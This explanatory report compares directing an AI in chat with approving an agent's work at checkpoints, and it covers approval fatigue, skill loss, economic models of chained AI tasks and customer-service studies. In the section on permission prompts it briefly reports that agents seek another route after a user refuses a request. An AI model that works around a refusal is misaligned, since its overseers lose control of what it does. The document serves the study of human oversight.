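# Where people sit in AI-assisted work: directing a chat or approving at checkpoints

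## The two positions and how to compare them

People who use generative AI at work sit in one of two positions. In the chat pattern, a person directs a language model in conversation, reads each answer and decides what to do with it. In the checkpoint pattern, a person hands over a task and the AI carries it out, while the person approves, reviews or intervenes at set points. The checkpoint pattern requires an agent, meaning an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages.

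The balance between the two positions is shifting. According to the newest edition of the Economic Index, Anthropic's series of reports on how people use its Claude models, most use of Claude a year earlier was conversational, and sessions now increasingly consist of long agentic tasks. Policymakers and AI companies have mostly responded by calling for a "human in the loop". This phrase hides the difference between the positions, because it covers both a person who writes every request and reads every answer and a person who repeatedly clicks "approve". Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) object in the position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that having an overseer does not guarantee reliable oversight.

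### One sales report, prepared twice

A monthly sales report is an ordinary task that can show the difference between the two positions. Anthropic analysed 1.2 million May 2026 sessions of Cowork, its agent for office work, and The Decoder lists generating reports among the most frequent uses.

In the chat pattern, the model produces only text and the person does everything else. Suppose a sales manager has to send her directors a report on March. She exports the month's orders from the company database, pastes the table into the chat window and asks for a two-page report organized by region. The draft shows 12% growth in the north. She knows that the north's largest customer cancelled an order in the last week of March, so she checks the table again, sees that it still counts cancelled orders as sales, and asks for a version without them. She uses two more messages to have the model shorten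 the opening and fix the tone. Then she pastes the text into the company's template and emails it.

In the checkpoint pattern, she writes one instruction. The agent returns a plan to query the orders database, compare March with February, draw a chart for each region, write a two-page report, and email the directors. She accepts it. The agent then requests permission to run a database query, run a script, and save a file in a shared folder, one at a time, and she grants each request. Twenty minutes later, the finished report is on her screen. She reads it and approves the email.

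If the query counted cancelled orders, the 12% is still there. It now comes from one line of code in a request she approved before any figure existed, and she sees it as a bar in a tidy chart. She can still catch the mistake because she knows as much about the customer as before, but she never handled the table that prompted her to check in the chat. However, she could have prevented the mistake earlier than in the chat by adding "leave out cancelled orders" to the plan.

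### Five forms of checkpoint

The manager met three kinds of checkpoint. The first was plan approval, where the person accepts or rejects the agent's proposed plan before work starts. This takes little effort and comes early enough that any part of the work can still be changed. Its weakness is that a plan only describes intended work. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent would do.

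Next came permission prompts, which ask the user to approve one action just before the agent takes it. Products differ in how much an approval covers. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that the coding agents Copilot CLI and Codex separate a one-off approval from broader permission that lasts for a session or longer. The effect of a refusal can also be unclear, because agents look for another route after being refused. After refusing several requests, one practitioner in the study could no longer tell whether the agent was respecting the boundary they had tried to set. Some systems offer more than approval or refusal. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Amazon's Bedrock Agents, which offer both simple confirmation and a "return of control", where the operator can change an action's parameters or add context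 before it runs.

The manager's last step was output review, a check of the finished work before anyone uses it, sends it or merges it (adds new code to a shared program). This is the form closest to ordinary office practice, where a superior reads a draft. It does not address side effects that have already happened, such as a file the agent overwrote while producing a good report.

Two other forms, escalation and interruption, did not occur in her case. Escalation means the AI handles most cases alone and passes exceptions to a person. If the company had forty branches, the agent might send out thirty-seven reports and hand her the three whose totals did not match the accounts. The system then selects what she sees, so an error that no rule catches never reaches her. Interruption means a person decides, unprompted, to stop or redirect an agent while it is working. For example, she might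 glance at the screen, see the agent querying last year's orders, and halt it. She isn't asked to look, so interruption depends on her watching and understanding what she sees.

Set side by side, the patterns differ in the following ways.

| | Chat pattern | Checkpoint pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts each step | The person, with each message | The agent, once the person has set the task |
| What the person sees | Each answer, before using it | Plans, requests, exceptions or finished work, depending on the checkpoint; the steps between only on looking for them |
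| How many decisions the person makes | At least one per answer, mostly about content | Anything from one to dozens, often a plain yes or no |
| Who executes | The person | The agent |

The row on decisions is the least settled, because the checkpoint pattern can require very few decisions or a great many. At the low end, the median session that produces a blog post or article in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, contains a single human prompt, according to the company's newest data. The median conversation that produces one in chat or Cowork takes 13 rounds of back-and-forth, even though the requests are similar.

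Claude Code also shows that one product can involve both patterns. A programmer directs the coding agent by typing to it, as in any chat. The agent then edits files and runs commands, while the programmer approves plans, responds to permission prompts and reviews finished code. Mitchell and colleagues describe this as a double role, in which the user pursues their own goal through the system and also has to judge whether each step is accurate and safe. It therefore makes more sense to ask which position a person holds at a given moment in the work than which kind of tool they are using.

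Which position people take still depends partly on the product. Anthropic rates how much each session leaves to the model's judgment on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average is 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork. About two thirds of that gap comes from people delegating more on the same tasks, and the rest comes from a different mix of tasks. Stronger models do not fully explain the gap, which was still 0.26 points among sessions that all ran on Sonnet.

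### Four measures

The first measure is output per hour of the person's time, including time spent checking. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August interactive agents at the company worked six hours for every hour employees worked. They also estimate that even non-technical employees would need half the working week to read everything their agents produced. Output per person still rose, which implies that employees read much of the agents' output only partly or not at all. This is one firm, and it sells the agents, but any firm with a similar ratio would have the same difficulty checking their output.

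Speed has to be weighed against the detection rate, which is the share of actual errors or harmful actions that the check catches. In the manager's case there was one error that mattered, and she either caught it or did not. Over a year of reports the rate can be measured, but only if somebody later finds out which reports were wrong.

Quality of oversight is harder to assess. It depends on whether the person had the relevant information, enough time, knowledge of the subject and the power to stop the action. A reviewer can have all of these and still miss an error, or have none and reach the right decision by luck. Mitchell and colleagues suggest some observable signs. Attention is probably slipping if the time spent on each review falls while the approval rate stays constant, if that time does not grow as the agent's operations become more complex, or if the reviewer no longer asks for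 additional information when the stakes rise. However, collecting this data is workplace surveillance, and an employer could use it for performance ratings.

The last measure is accountability, meaning who answers for an error once it has done damage. In the chat, the manager sent the report herself. With the agent, there is a record that she approved sending it. Law and professional rules differ by field on whether such a click should carry the same weight as writing the report.

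### What an approval rate leaves out

Companies that run agents can also easily log the approval rate, which is the share of requests that a person approves. Because it counts approvals whether or not the requests deserved them, it doesn't measure oversight, and a high rate is not evidence that the agent is trustworthy or that the reviewer is careless.

Suppose 30 of 1,000 requests are harmful. A reviewer who refuses exactly those 30 has an approval rate of 97% and a detection rate of 100%. A second reviewer, who refuses 30 harmless requests and approves every harmful one, also has an approval rate of 97%, but his detection rate is zero. A third, who refuses 30 requests at random, has the same approval rate and catches 0.9 harmful requests on average, a detection rate of about 3%. A lower approval rate doesn't guarantee better detection. A reviewer who approves only 90% refuses 100 requests,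 at least 70 of them harmless, and may still miss all 30 harmful ones.

The same problem arises when a rate changes over time. Approvals will rise if the agent makes fewer bad requests, but also if the reviewer stops reading them. *Let the Agent Do It?* makes this point about repeated approval, which may come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving as easily as from growing trust.

To calculate a detection rate, someone has to know which requests were bad. Researchers can ensure this by writing the bad requests themselves. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), for instance, participants whom the system asked for approval at each step approved 96 of the 238 overreaching actions they saw. Mitchell and colleagues propose that employers similarly plant known errors in an agent's output during daily work and count how many the reviewer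 catches.

Mitchell and colleagues also worry about using approvals to train models. Developers commonly train models on human feedback, and if they count a tired reviewer's "yes" as a success, training will favour whatever tired reviewers approve, such as confident summaries or simplified plans that are easy to skim. The researchers present this as a potential loop and do not measure it in a deployed agent. The possibility is still a reason to check approvals against some independent measure before using them for training.

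### Why checking gets worse

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, is one of two separate problems that make a person approve what they should refuse. It can occur with the first answer, and the chat pattern does not protect against it. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which users took a chatbot's fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. The sales manager who reads "the north grew by 12%" in good prose is exposed to this bias in both versions of her task.

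Approval fatigue is the decline in scrutiny as a person answers many similar requests. Because it depends on repetition, it mainly affects the checkpoint pattern, especially permission prompts. Adding prompts to make an agent safer can therefore make it less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two versions of a guard, a program that decides which of an agent's actions need human approval. One escalates five actions a day and the other escalates five hundred. A reviewer who did nothing else for eight hours would have under a minute for each of the five hundred. If every request uses up some attention, then past a certain point additional requests reduce the number of harmful actions caught, so it is safer to escalate only some actions. This result comes from a model run on scored data, without human reviewers, so it shows that extra requests can reduce safety but not at what point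 they would do so for real people.

An older problem is that supervisors can lose the skill they need to take over. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) discusses process plants and flight decks where automatic controls did the routine work. Designers left human operators whatever they couldn't automate, including taking over when the automatic system failed. But skills deteriorate without use. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly with a few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects, and a formerly experienced operator who has spent months monitoring may have become an inexperienced one. Knowledge fades too, because people readily recall only what they use often. The operator also lacks a current picture of the plant. Bainbridge mentions manual operators who came into the control room up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for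 the process, which an operator called in by an alarm has no time to do.

Operators also struggle to monitor automatic systems. Bainbridge cites vigilance studies which found that even highly motivated people can keep effective visual attention for only about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If the company installed the computer because it decides better than the operator, the operator has no good basis for overruling it. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

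The half-hour limit applies least to a manager with an agent. A finished sales report waits until she has time to read it, and a stream of permission prompts is unlike a dial that never moves. The argument about skill seems to apply almost unchanged. A manager who has not built a sales report by hand for two years will be slower to suspect that the total includes cancelled orders, and a successor who never built one may not suspect it at all. Bainbridge anticipated this second case, writing that automated plants were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have.

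She would also have had doubts about planted errors. She thought it was a mistake to raise the rate of computer failures artificially to keep operators alert, because operators would stop trusting the system. She and Mitchell and colleagues disagree less than it seems, because an occasional planted error, disclosed afterwards, measures a reviewer's attention without making the agent look much less reliable than it is. Her objection would apply to planting errors steadily to keep the reviewer alert.

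These problems may pass, since people learned when to trust search engines and autocomplete and may learn the same with agents. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while a multi-step plan is running. There is still little evidence on skill loss among users of agents. In Anthropic's survey of about 9,700 Claude users, those who delegated most reported learning at the same rate as everyone else. But people who have lost a skill through disuse are poorly placed to report it, and Anthropic says these self-assessments do not rule out a loss of skill.

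### How common each pattern is

The Economic Index has the most detailed figures on this, but only for Anthropic's customers. Anthropic sorts conversations into "automation" and "augmentation". Automation covers directive use, where the person gives a task and the model completes it with little back-and-forth, and feedback loops, such as asking for an edit to an email and then for a more casual version. Augmentation covers working on a task by iteration, having the model check one's work, and learning.

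Anthropic (2026) classed 52% of November 2025 conversations on Claude.ai, its chat product, as augmented and 45% as automated. These shares fluctuate, with directive conversations alone rising from 27% in January 2025 to 39% in August, then falling to 32% in November. PPC Land, a trade publication, puts augmentation at 53% for February 2026. Automation has been more common through the API, which companies use to build Claude into their own software. Anthropic's September 2025 report classed 77% of business use there as automated. That figure is now too high, because Anthropic (2026) reported a sharp fall in API automation by February 2026, though API workflows were still far more likely than chats to be directive.

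These categories fit the two positions only loosely. Someone who asks a chatbot to translate a document, reads the translation and decides whether to use it counts as automating, but is in the chat position as defined above. An API call that drafts a reply to a customer also counts as automated, whether an employee approves the reply or it goes out unread, because the transcript ends before that point. So the 45% overstates how much people hand over on Claude.ai, and the API figures do not show how many checkpoints there are, if any. Claude's users are also unusual. About 35% of Claude.ai conversations in February 2026 concerned computer and mathematical work.

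In the February data, users who had signed up at least six months earlier were more likely to iterate with Claude and less likely to give it directive tasks than newer users were. Anthropic had earlier guessed the opposite, that people start by chatting and move on to delegating. The longer-tenured users' conversations also succeeded more often, by 3 to 5 percentage points depending on what the analysis held constant. However, the comparison leaves out everyone who tried Claude and gave up, and the early adopters may have differed from later users to begin with.

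## What a human check costs: two economic models

Checking an agent's work takes a person time, and saving that time is a main reason to let the agent run on its own. Two economic models make the trade-off precise. One deals with how much work an AI should do before a person looks at it, the other with who should handle the problems an AI cannot solve. Both are meant to explain productivity and wages rather than oversight, but they rest on assumptions about who notices a failure.

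### From single steps to chains

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) describes production as a fixed sequence of steps that must all succeed for there to be any output. The firm assigns each step to a person or an AI and tries to use as little paid human time as possible.

Step $i$ takes a person $t_i^M$ minutes to do manually. In an augmented step, the AI does the work, and a person spends $t_i^A$ minutes per attempt writing the request and checking the result. Each attempt succeeds with probability $q_i$, and the person repeats the process until one does. A success takes $1/q_i$ attempts on average, so the step takes an average of $t_i^A/q_i$ minutes of human time. If each attempt takes five minutes and succeeds half the time, the step takes ten minutes on average. An automated step takes no human time, because nobody looks at its output before the next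 step uses it.

Automated steps occur only inside an AI chain, a run of consecutive AI steps in which a person verifies only the last output. If the chain runs from step $\ell$ to step $r$, its expected cost is

$$\frac{t_r^A}{\prod_{i=\ell}^{r} q_i}$$

The numerator is the time for one check of the final output. The denominator multiplies the steps' success probabilities, since every step has to work for the result to be right. Adding an earlier step shrinks the denominator but leaves the numerator unchanged, so a longer chain takes more checking time only because it fails more often.

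The paper's example is a data scientist who defines a business question, fetches data, builds an analysis, drafts a report and presents it. She could do the analysis herself and have the AI draft the report. Or she could have the AI fetch the data, run the analysis and draft the report, and check only the report. Demirer and colleagues assume that checking the report takes the same amount of time either way.

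A series of augmented steps is close to the chat pattern, and a chain is the checkpoint pattern with output review as its only checkpoint. The model does not include plan approval, but a correction at that stage, such as the sales manager's "leave out cancelled orders", would raise the chance that the chain succeeds.

### One check or three

The following illustration does not come from the paper. Suppose the sales manager's agent queries the database, draws the charts and writes the text. Each step succeeds with probability 0.9, independently of the others, and each check takes five minutes. If she checks every step, she spends 3 × 5/0.9 = 16.7 minutes on average. If she checks only the finished report, all three steps have to succeed together, which happens with probability 0.729, and she spends 5/0.729 = 6.9 minutes on average.

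Checking every step becomes faster when the agent is much less reliable. At a success rate of 0.5 per step, checking every step takes 30 minutes and checking only the end takes 40, because seven out of eight finished reports are wrong and she has to read each one to find out. The two methods take the same time when $15/q = 5/q^3$, at a success rate of about 0.58.

Above that point, the chain of steps that takes the least of a manager's time quickly gets very long. In a long workflow, if the agent succeeds at each step 90% of the time, she would minimise her time by checking after every nine or ten steps. At 99%, she would check after every hundred or so. At both lengths, only a little over a third of attempts succeed, so she would have to rely heavily on her judgment to reject nearly two of every three results she read.

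The advantage of a single final check also depends on that check taking no longer than any other. Demirer and colleagues mention that a firm could need extra checking time for every step in the chain, and argue that chaining is still worthwhile as long as this extra time is less than the added step would take on its own. In the illustration, the manager could spend up to 3.6 extra minutes on each of the two hidden steps before the single check lost its advantage. If she needed the full five minutes for each, checking at the end would take 15/0.729 = 20.6 minutes. That is longer than checking each step as she goes, because an error in the query would waste the time she spent checking the charts and the text.

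The model overstates the work involved in long chains because it requires the AI to redo the entire chain after a failure. In practice, a manager who spots the cancelled orders can ask for that correction alone. But the model also understates the risk of repeated failure, because it treats each attempt as independent. An agent that does not know the table contains cancelled orders will probably make the same mistake again. The model also assumes that failed attempts do no damage, which is more realistic for a draft report than for an email that has already been sent.

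### Steps that people do better

If each step stood alone, the firm would give it to the human or the AI, whichever could do it at lower cost. Economists call this comparative advantage, and it may not hold when steps are chained together. The paper's example has three consecutive steps, with costs in units of time. The last column applies the formula for an augmented step.

| | By hand | One check of the AI | AI success rate | With AI, as a single step |
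|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive step | 25 | 25 | 0.95 | 26.3 |
| Hard step | 6 | 3.5 | 0.3 | 11.7 |
| Easy step | 8 | 4 | 0.9 | 4.4 |

If each step is considered separately, a person should do the expensive step and the hard step, and the AI should do the easy one, for a total cost of 35.4. But if the AI does all three and a person checks only the result of the easy step, the cost is 4/(0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9) = 15.6.

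The AI gets the hard step because of the steps next to it, even though it fails at the hard step seven times out of ten and a person needs about half the time. Extending the chain backwards from the easy step to include only the hard step would add 10.4 units of repeated checking and save only 6 units of manual work. But the hard step lies between the easy step and the expensive one, and a chain cannot skip a step. Extending the chain to the expensive step saves 25 units, because nobody then has to do or check that step. Demirer and colleagues prove that this can happen however large the person's advantage on a step is, if the neighbouring steps have suitable costs. The proof holds the rest of the workflow fixed, so it doesn't show which arrangement has the lowest total cost for the whole workflow.

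For the same reason, both the number of steps and their order matter. The paper's example has two hard steps like the one above and two easier ones. Each easier step takes 8 units by hand or 6 units per check with AI, which succeeds 70% of the time. When hard and easy steps alternate, a person does all four, which takes 28 units. When the two easy steps are adjacent, AI can do both under a single check for 6/0.49 = 12.2 units instead of 16, and the total falls to 24.2. An estimate of how many of a job's steps AI can do would be the same for both orders.

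To measure this, the paper introduces a fragmentation index, which is lower when the steps that suit AI are close together. The index is the expected cost of a simple plan made by someone who can foresee which steps the AI will get right on the first attempt. If every check takes the same time, the index is between 0.125 and 1.25 times the lowest cost the firm can actually achieve. Because that range is tenfold, the index is a rough guide to what AI would save in a particular workflow.

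### Why gains can arrive in jumps

The success probabilities rise as AI gets better. Demirer and colleagues write them as $q_i = \alpha^{d_i}$, where $\alpha$ is the general quality of the AI, between 0 and 1, and $d_i$ is the difficulty of the step. They then examine a workflow with two steps, one hard ($d_1 = 11$) and one easy ($d_2 = 1$), which take the same times as the hard and easy steps in the table.

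While $\alpha$ is below 0.5, a person does both steps at a cost of 14, and improvements in the AI have no effect. Between 0.5 and about 0.92, the AI does the easy step, and the cost slowly falls to about 10.3. Above 0.92, chaining both steps is cheapest, and the cost drops towards 4 as the AI approaches perfection. The last 0.08 of quality saves 6.3 units, compared with 3.7 for the 0.42 before it. The paper links this to the "productivity J-curve", in which technologies such as electricity brought modest gains until firms reorganised production around them.

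The person's involvement also changes in jumps. Just below the threshold, they do the hard step by hand and know what went into it. They see only the output of the easy step once quality is just above the threshold, even though the chain still fails about six times in ten at that quality.

### When the check itself fails

The paper's model so far assumes that the worker recognises every failure she sees. She repeats an AI attempt until it succeeds, and neither the cost formulas nor the proofs allow for her accepting a wrong result or rejecting a right one.

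In the sales report example, suppose the manager catches half of all failures and never rejects good work. If she checks every step, 94.7% of the steps she accepts are right (0.9/0.95), so about 15% of the reports she accepts contain an error (1 − 0.947³). If she checks only the finished report, about 16% of the reports she accepts are wrong (1 − 0.729/(0.729 + 0.271 × 0.5)). A single check at the end is therefore almost as safe as three, provided it is as good at catching failures as each of the three.

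The manager's check may well be worse, because she no longer handles the table where she spotted the cancelled orders. If the long chain is harder to read and she catches only a fifth of its failures, 23% of accepted reports are wrong.

| | Minutes of checking per report | Accepted reports that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Every step checked, half of failures caught | 15.8 | 15% |
| Only the end checked, half of failures caught | 5.8 | 16% |
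| Only the end checked, a fifth of failures caught | 5.3 | 23% |

The times are shorter than in the error-free version because the agent does not redo work when the reviewer overlooks a failure. The least attentive reviewer is therefore the fastest, and a firm that measures only output per hour would rate her highest.

Whether the single check is still worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong report does. If it is as good as the others, it saves ten minutes per report but lets through seven more wrong reports per thousand. Checking every step would then be better only if each of those reports did the company harm equal to at least about 24 hours of work. If the single check catches only a fifth of failures, that threshold falls to a little over two hours, which the harm from a wrong sales figure shown to the directors could easily exceed.

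Missed failures matter most in chains with a low success rate. The chain in the paper's table, which cut the cost from 35.4 to 15.6, succeeds about once in four attempts. If the reviewer caught half of the failures, 59% of accepted results would be wrong. If a person did the expensive and hard steps without error and the AI did only the easy one, the share would be 5%. So the model's most striking result, that AI should take over a step at which it usually fails, holds only if the reviewer is very good at catching failures. A catch rate of half is not unreasonably low, since participants in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* stopped about 60% of the overreaching actions they saw.

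### Evidence from occupations and business processes

Demirer and colleagues test their model on two sets of data. One is O\*NET, the US database of occupations, which lists roughly 18,000 tasks for more than 850 occupations. They count a task as exposed to AI if human raters judged that a language model could at least halve the time it takes. They determine whether AI actually does the task from Anthropic's data on what people use Claude for. O\*NET does not include the order in which people do their tasks, so they used GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI language model, to put each occupation's tasks in the most reasonable order.

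The other data set is the American Productivity & Quality Center's Process Classification Framework. It covers business processes such as procurement and order management, with 13,482 steps in 525 groups, and practitioners recorded the order of the steps themselves. It has no information on AI, so the researchers matched each step to the O\*NET task with the most similar wording and copied that task's label. Only 4% of the steps are labeled as done by AI, compared with 13% in O\*NET.

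If firms use chains, AI-executed steps should come in runs. They do so more than in 1,000 random reshuffles of each data set, but the runs are short, averaging 1.45 steps in O\*NET and 1.16 in the business processes. The 1.16 average means that at least 84% of the runs in the business processes are a single step, which is a chain only in the paper's formal sense.

The model also implies that AI is more likely to do a step when it does the neighboring steps. To test this, the researchers compared similar tasks in different occupations. When AI was used on an adjacent task, the probability that it was used on the task itself was 11 percentage points higher. The difference fell to between 4 and 6 points when they compared only within families of occupations or types of activity. In these narrower comparisons, AI use on tasks two places away made no detectable difference. The business-process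 data had too few comparable steps for the same test.

The last prediction is that AI does less of the work when the exposed steps are scattered. In the business processes, when fragmentation was one standard deviation higher, the share of steps done by AI was 0.26 to 0.35 standard deviations lower, for the same share of exposed steps. In O\*NET the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. Demirer and colleagues think this is because GPT-5-mini's orderings of steps are less accurate than recorded ones. The effect may also be limited to the narrower range of work that the business processes cover.

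The language model that ordered the tasks may tend to put similar ones together, such as all the writing. AI use would then appear in runs even if people do those tasks weeks apart. The researchers reached the same conclusions with ten other prompts and when they dropped rarely performed tasks. They also had the model order the steps in the business processes and in eight event logs, which are computer records of work as it happened, and report that it recovered the true order "to a substantial degree". The runs in the business processes are better evidence because no language model arranged those steps. But neighbouring steps often have similar wording, so matching by wording could give them the same label.

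Neither data set records checks, which is a larger gap. Anthropic's data show which tasks people use Claude for, and the tests treat augmented and automated steps alike. An analyst who uses Claude for two adjacent tasks in separate chats and reads both answers closely counts the same as one who has Claude do both and reads only the final answer. The results are also associations, as Demirer and colleagues stress. They show that AI use clusters in a workflow, but not that people have stopped checking between steps.

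### Who handles the exceptions

In the long run, firms can also change who does the checking. Demirer and colleagues extend their model to jobs and wages. They assume that a job's cost to the firm is its total skill requirement multiplied by its total time, including the time to hand work to the next person. A chain requires only the skill to verify its last output, so the firm might hire "a single, potentially lower-skill worker" to verify it. The model does not predict whether jobs will become broader or narrower, because AI makes it cheaper both to combine tasks and to hand them over. Demirer and colleagues treat the skill of checking as something the firm can buy separately from the skill of doing the work. Bainbridge's account of operators who lost their feel for the process gives reason to doubt this.

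Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, put the most knowledgeable people in that position instead. In their model a person has knowledge $z$ between 0 and 1, which is the share of problems she can solve alone. A worker who gets stuck asks a more knowledgeable "solver", and each request uses up a fraction $h$ of the solver's time, whether or not the solver knows the answer. One solver can therefore support $n(z)$ workers, where

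$$h \times n(z) \times (1-z) = 1$$

If $h$ is one half and the workers solve 80% of problems alone, one solver can support ten workers. Economists call this arrangement management by exception, and it is the same as escalation.

Ide and Talamàs add an AI with a fixed level of knowledge, $z_{AI}$, in two versions. The non-autonomous version is only a co-pilot, which gives advice when a person doing the work gets stuck, and is close to the chat pattern. The autonomous version can also be a co-worker, which does the work itself and passes problems it cannot solve to a person.

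Who gains depends on the version. The table applies the paper's equations to a case the paper plots, in which people's knowledge is evenly spread, $h$ is one half and the AI can solve 85% of problems. Wages are in units of output.

| Person | Without AI | AI as co-pilot only | Autonomous AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves nothing alone | 0.36 | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Knows as much as the AI | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
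| Solves everything | 1.58 | 1.24 | 2.00 |

The least knowledgeable workers gain most from an AI co-pilot. It lets them solve 85% of problems, and its advice is nearly free because the AI cannot earn anything by working alone. If the AI could earn money alone, firms would have to pay for its time and these workers would gain less. The most knowledgeable workers lose from the co-pilot because it competes with their advice. With autonomous AI, each of them can support about 13 agents that bring them only the hardest 15% of problems.

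A weaker autonomous AI can leave the least knowledgeable people worse off. If the AI knows roughly as much as ordinary workers did, the best problem solvers switch to helping AI agents, and the remaining human workers get less knowledgeable help. Ide and Talamàs see a parallel in investment banks, where junior analysts have become more distant from senior partners as AI takes over tasks that once involved the analysts.

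Total output is always higher with autonomous AI. This follows almost directly from the model's assumptions, because autonomous AI can do everything the co-pilot can and more, and there is more computing power than people need for advice. Ide and Talamàs conclude that regulators who limit autonomy would lower output but make incomes more equal. They also use the distinction between the two kinds of AI to explain why experiments with AI assistants often find the largest gains among novices, while job postings after ChatGPT's release fell for entry-level office work and rose for executives. In their view, the experiments test co-pilots, while the postings suggest that firms see AI more as a basic co-worker, though postings can change for many other reasons.

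Ide and Talamàs assume that an unsolved problem produces nothing and that the worker, whether human or AI, detects when it can't solve a problem and refers it to the solver. The second assumption is the weak point for oversight, because a language model can give a confident wrong answer without referring the problem, and the firm then counts the case as solved. Demirer and colleagues assume instead that the person recognises every failure.

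Their model also ranks people and AI on a single scale of knowledge, so whoever ranks higher can solve every problem that those below can. *The Turing Valley* (2024) drops this assumption and gives each problem two dimensions. Solving a problem takes enough knowledge in both, so a person and a machine can each be stronger in one. The sales manager, for example, could not write the database query, while her agent lacks information about the cancelled order. Passing problems on then has benefits that a single-scale model leaves out, because the two can combine their knowledge and a failed first attempt helps identify which problems need someone else.

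## Customer service and hiring: people in the conversation or behind it

A company that answers customers by chat can use AI in either of the two roles Ide and Talamàs describe. The AI can suggest replies to a support worker who stays in the conversation, or it can talk to customers itself and pass on only the cases it cannot resolve. Researchers have measured the first arrangement with large samples and comparison groups, but most available figures on the second come from the companies that run it.

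### Suggested replies on the support worker's screen

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 support workers at a Fortune 500 company that sells business software to small American firms. Most of the workers were in the Philippines. Chats averaged about 40 minutes, most of it spent finding out what was wrong. The AI tool followed each chat and suggested replies and links to the company's technical documents. Its developers had trained it on past conversations, giving extra weight to those of the best workers.

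The customer never saw the suggestions. The worker could send, change or ignore each one. Her role was close to that of someone directing a chat, because she decided what to do with each answer, although she had not asked for it.

The company introduced the tool gradually, mainly between autumn 2020 and early 2021, because only two people could train the staff and the budget covered a fixed number of users. Managers also tried to send members of the same team to different training sessions. In October 2020 about 5% of an average team had the tool, and by January 2021 70% had it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the staggered timing to compare each worker's change in performance after getting the tool with the change among colleagues who did not have it.

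This is weaker than random assignment, because managers chose who went first. Workers who eventually got the tool were already resolving 2.0 issues an hour before they had it, compared with 1.7 for those who never got it. Following the same workers over time removes fixed differences between them. Managers may still have picked people who were about to improve anyway, but an estimate based on when each worker's team first got access, rather than when the worker did, gave a larger effect.

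With the tool, workers resolved 15% more issues per hour, or about 2.3 instead of 2.0. Chats became 8.5% shorter, and workers handled more of them at once. The share of issues resolved stayed close to 82%, and customer satisfaction hardly changed. The least skilled fifth of workers resolved 36% more issues per hour, while the most skilled fifth had no significant gain. (The figures of 14% and 34% that are also cited come from the 2023 working paper.) Workers with two months' experience who used the tool did as well as workers with more than six months' experience who didn't.

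With the tool, the most skilled workers resolved a slightly smaller share of issues, and their customers were slightly less satisfied. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the tool may distract these workers, or tempt them to send an adequate suggestion instead of writing a better reply. On average, workers followed 38% of suggestions. The best workers' share rose over the months as quickly as everyone else's, even though the suggestions did not improve their work. This is consistent with automation bias in people who know more than the tool does, though the study cannot separate that from distraction. Following more suggestions could also harm the tool later, because its developers train it on the best workers' chats, which now contain more of its own suggestions. The researchers found no decline in the tool's quality during the period they studied.

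Brynjolfsson and colleagues also have some evidence on skill loss, which Bainbridge feared in operators who stop doing the work themselves. When the tool went down for minutes or hours, workers were still faster than before they first had it, which suggests they had not come to depend on it. The longer they had used the tool, the faster they were during outages, but the improvement appeared only among workers who had followed many suggestions from the start. Brynjolfsson and colleagues infer that workers learn by trying a suggestion and seeing how the customer reacts. Outages were rare, so the estimates are noisy, and they cover only the length of chats, not whether the worker solved the problem. The study also doesn't contradict Bainbridge's concern about operators who watch a machine do the work, because these workers were practising all day.

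The tool ran on GPT-3, and most of the rollout happened almost two years before ChatGPT came out, so the 15% is a poor guide to what a current model would add. The gap between novices' and experts' gains may not carry over either. A tool that imitates the best workers has little to offer them, but a model that can supply knowledge they lack might help them more.

### Happier customers who still come back

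*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Alibaba's randomised test of a similar tool on Taobao, its Chinese shopping platform. For four weeks in January and February 2024, the company gave the tool to 2,895 of 5,940 support workers, all of whom had been in the job for less than a year. They dealt with returns, refunds and late deliveries in chats that lasted about eight minutes. The tool worked only at the start of a chat, where it offered a diagnosis of the problem and a proposed solution. The worker could send a suggestion to the customer unedited with one click.

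| | Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Ni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who got the tool first | Managers decided, within training limits | Random assignment |
| Length of chats | 8.5% shorter | 1.1% shorter |
| Customers' opinion | No meaningful change | Up 0.04 on a five-point scale |
| Whether the problem was solved | No significant change in the resolution rate | No significant change in customers returning with the same issue |
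| The best workers | Small decline in quality | Lower ratings, more returning customers |

The Alibaba effects are small partly because they average over everyone who had access, and workers used a suggestion in only 21.5% of chats. About 18% of workers never used one.

Across the study, 38% of customers contacted Taobao again about the same issue within three days. Access to the tool made no detectable difference to that share, although customers gave the service better ratings. Ni and colleagues think both measures are needed, since a quicker and more pleasant chat is worth something even when it does not resolve the issue. Repeat contacts are the better measure of whether people catch errors, because a customer can end a chat pleased with a solution that later fails.

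On an average day, workers sent suggestions unedited in 22% of their chats and edited them before sending in 7%. The unedited share rose during the four weeks, while the edited share stayed level. The increase could reflect growing trust or mere habit, as a rising approval rate could.

Customers also wrote shorter messages, gave more one-word confirmations and uploaded fewer pictures. Ni and colleagues attribute this to workers taking more of a lead. That saves customers effort, but if a confident opening diagnosis discourages a customer from sending a photograph of a damaged parcel, the worker has less evidence to work with when the diagnosis is wrong.

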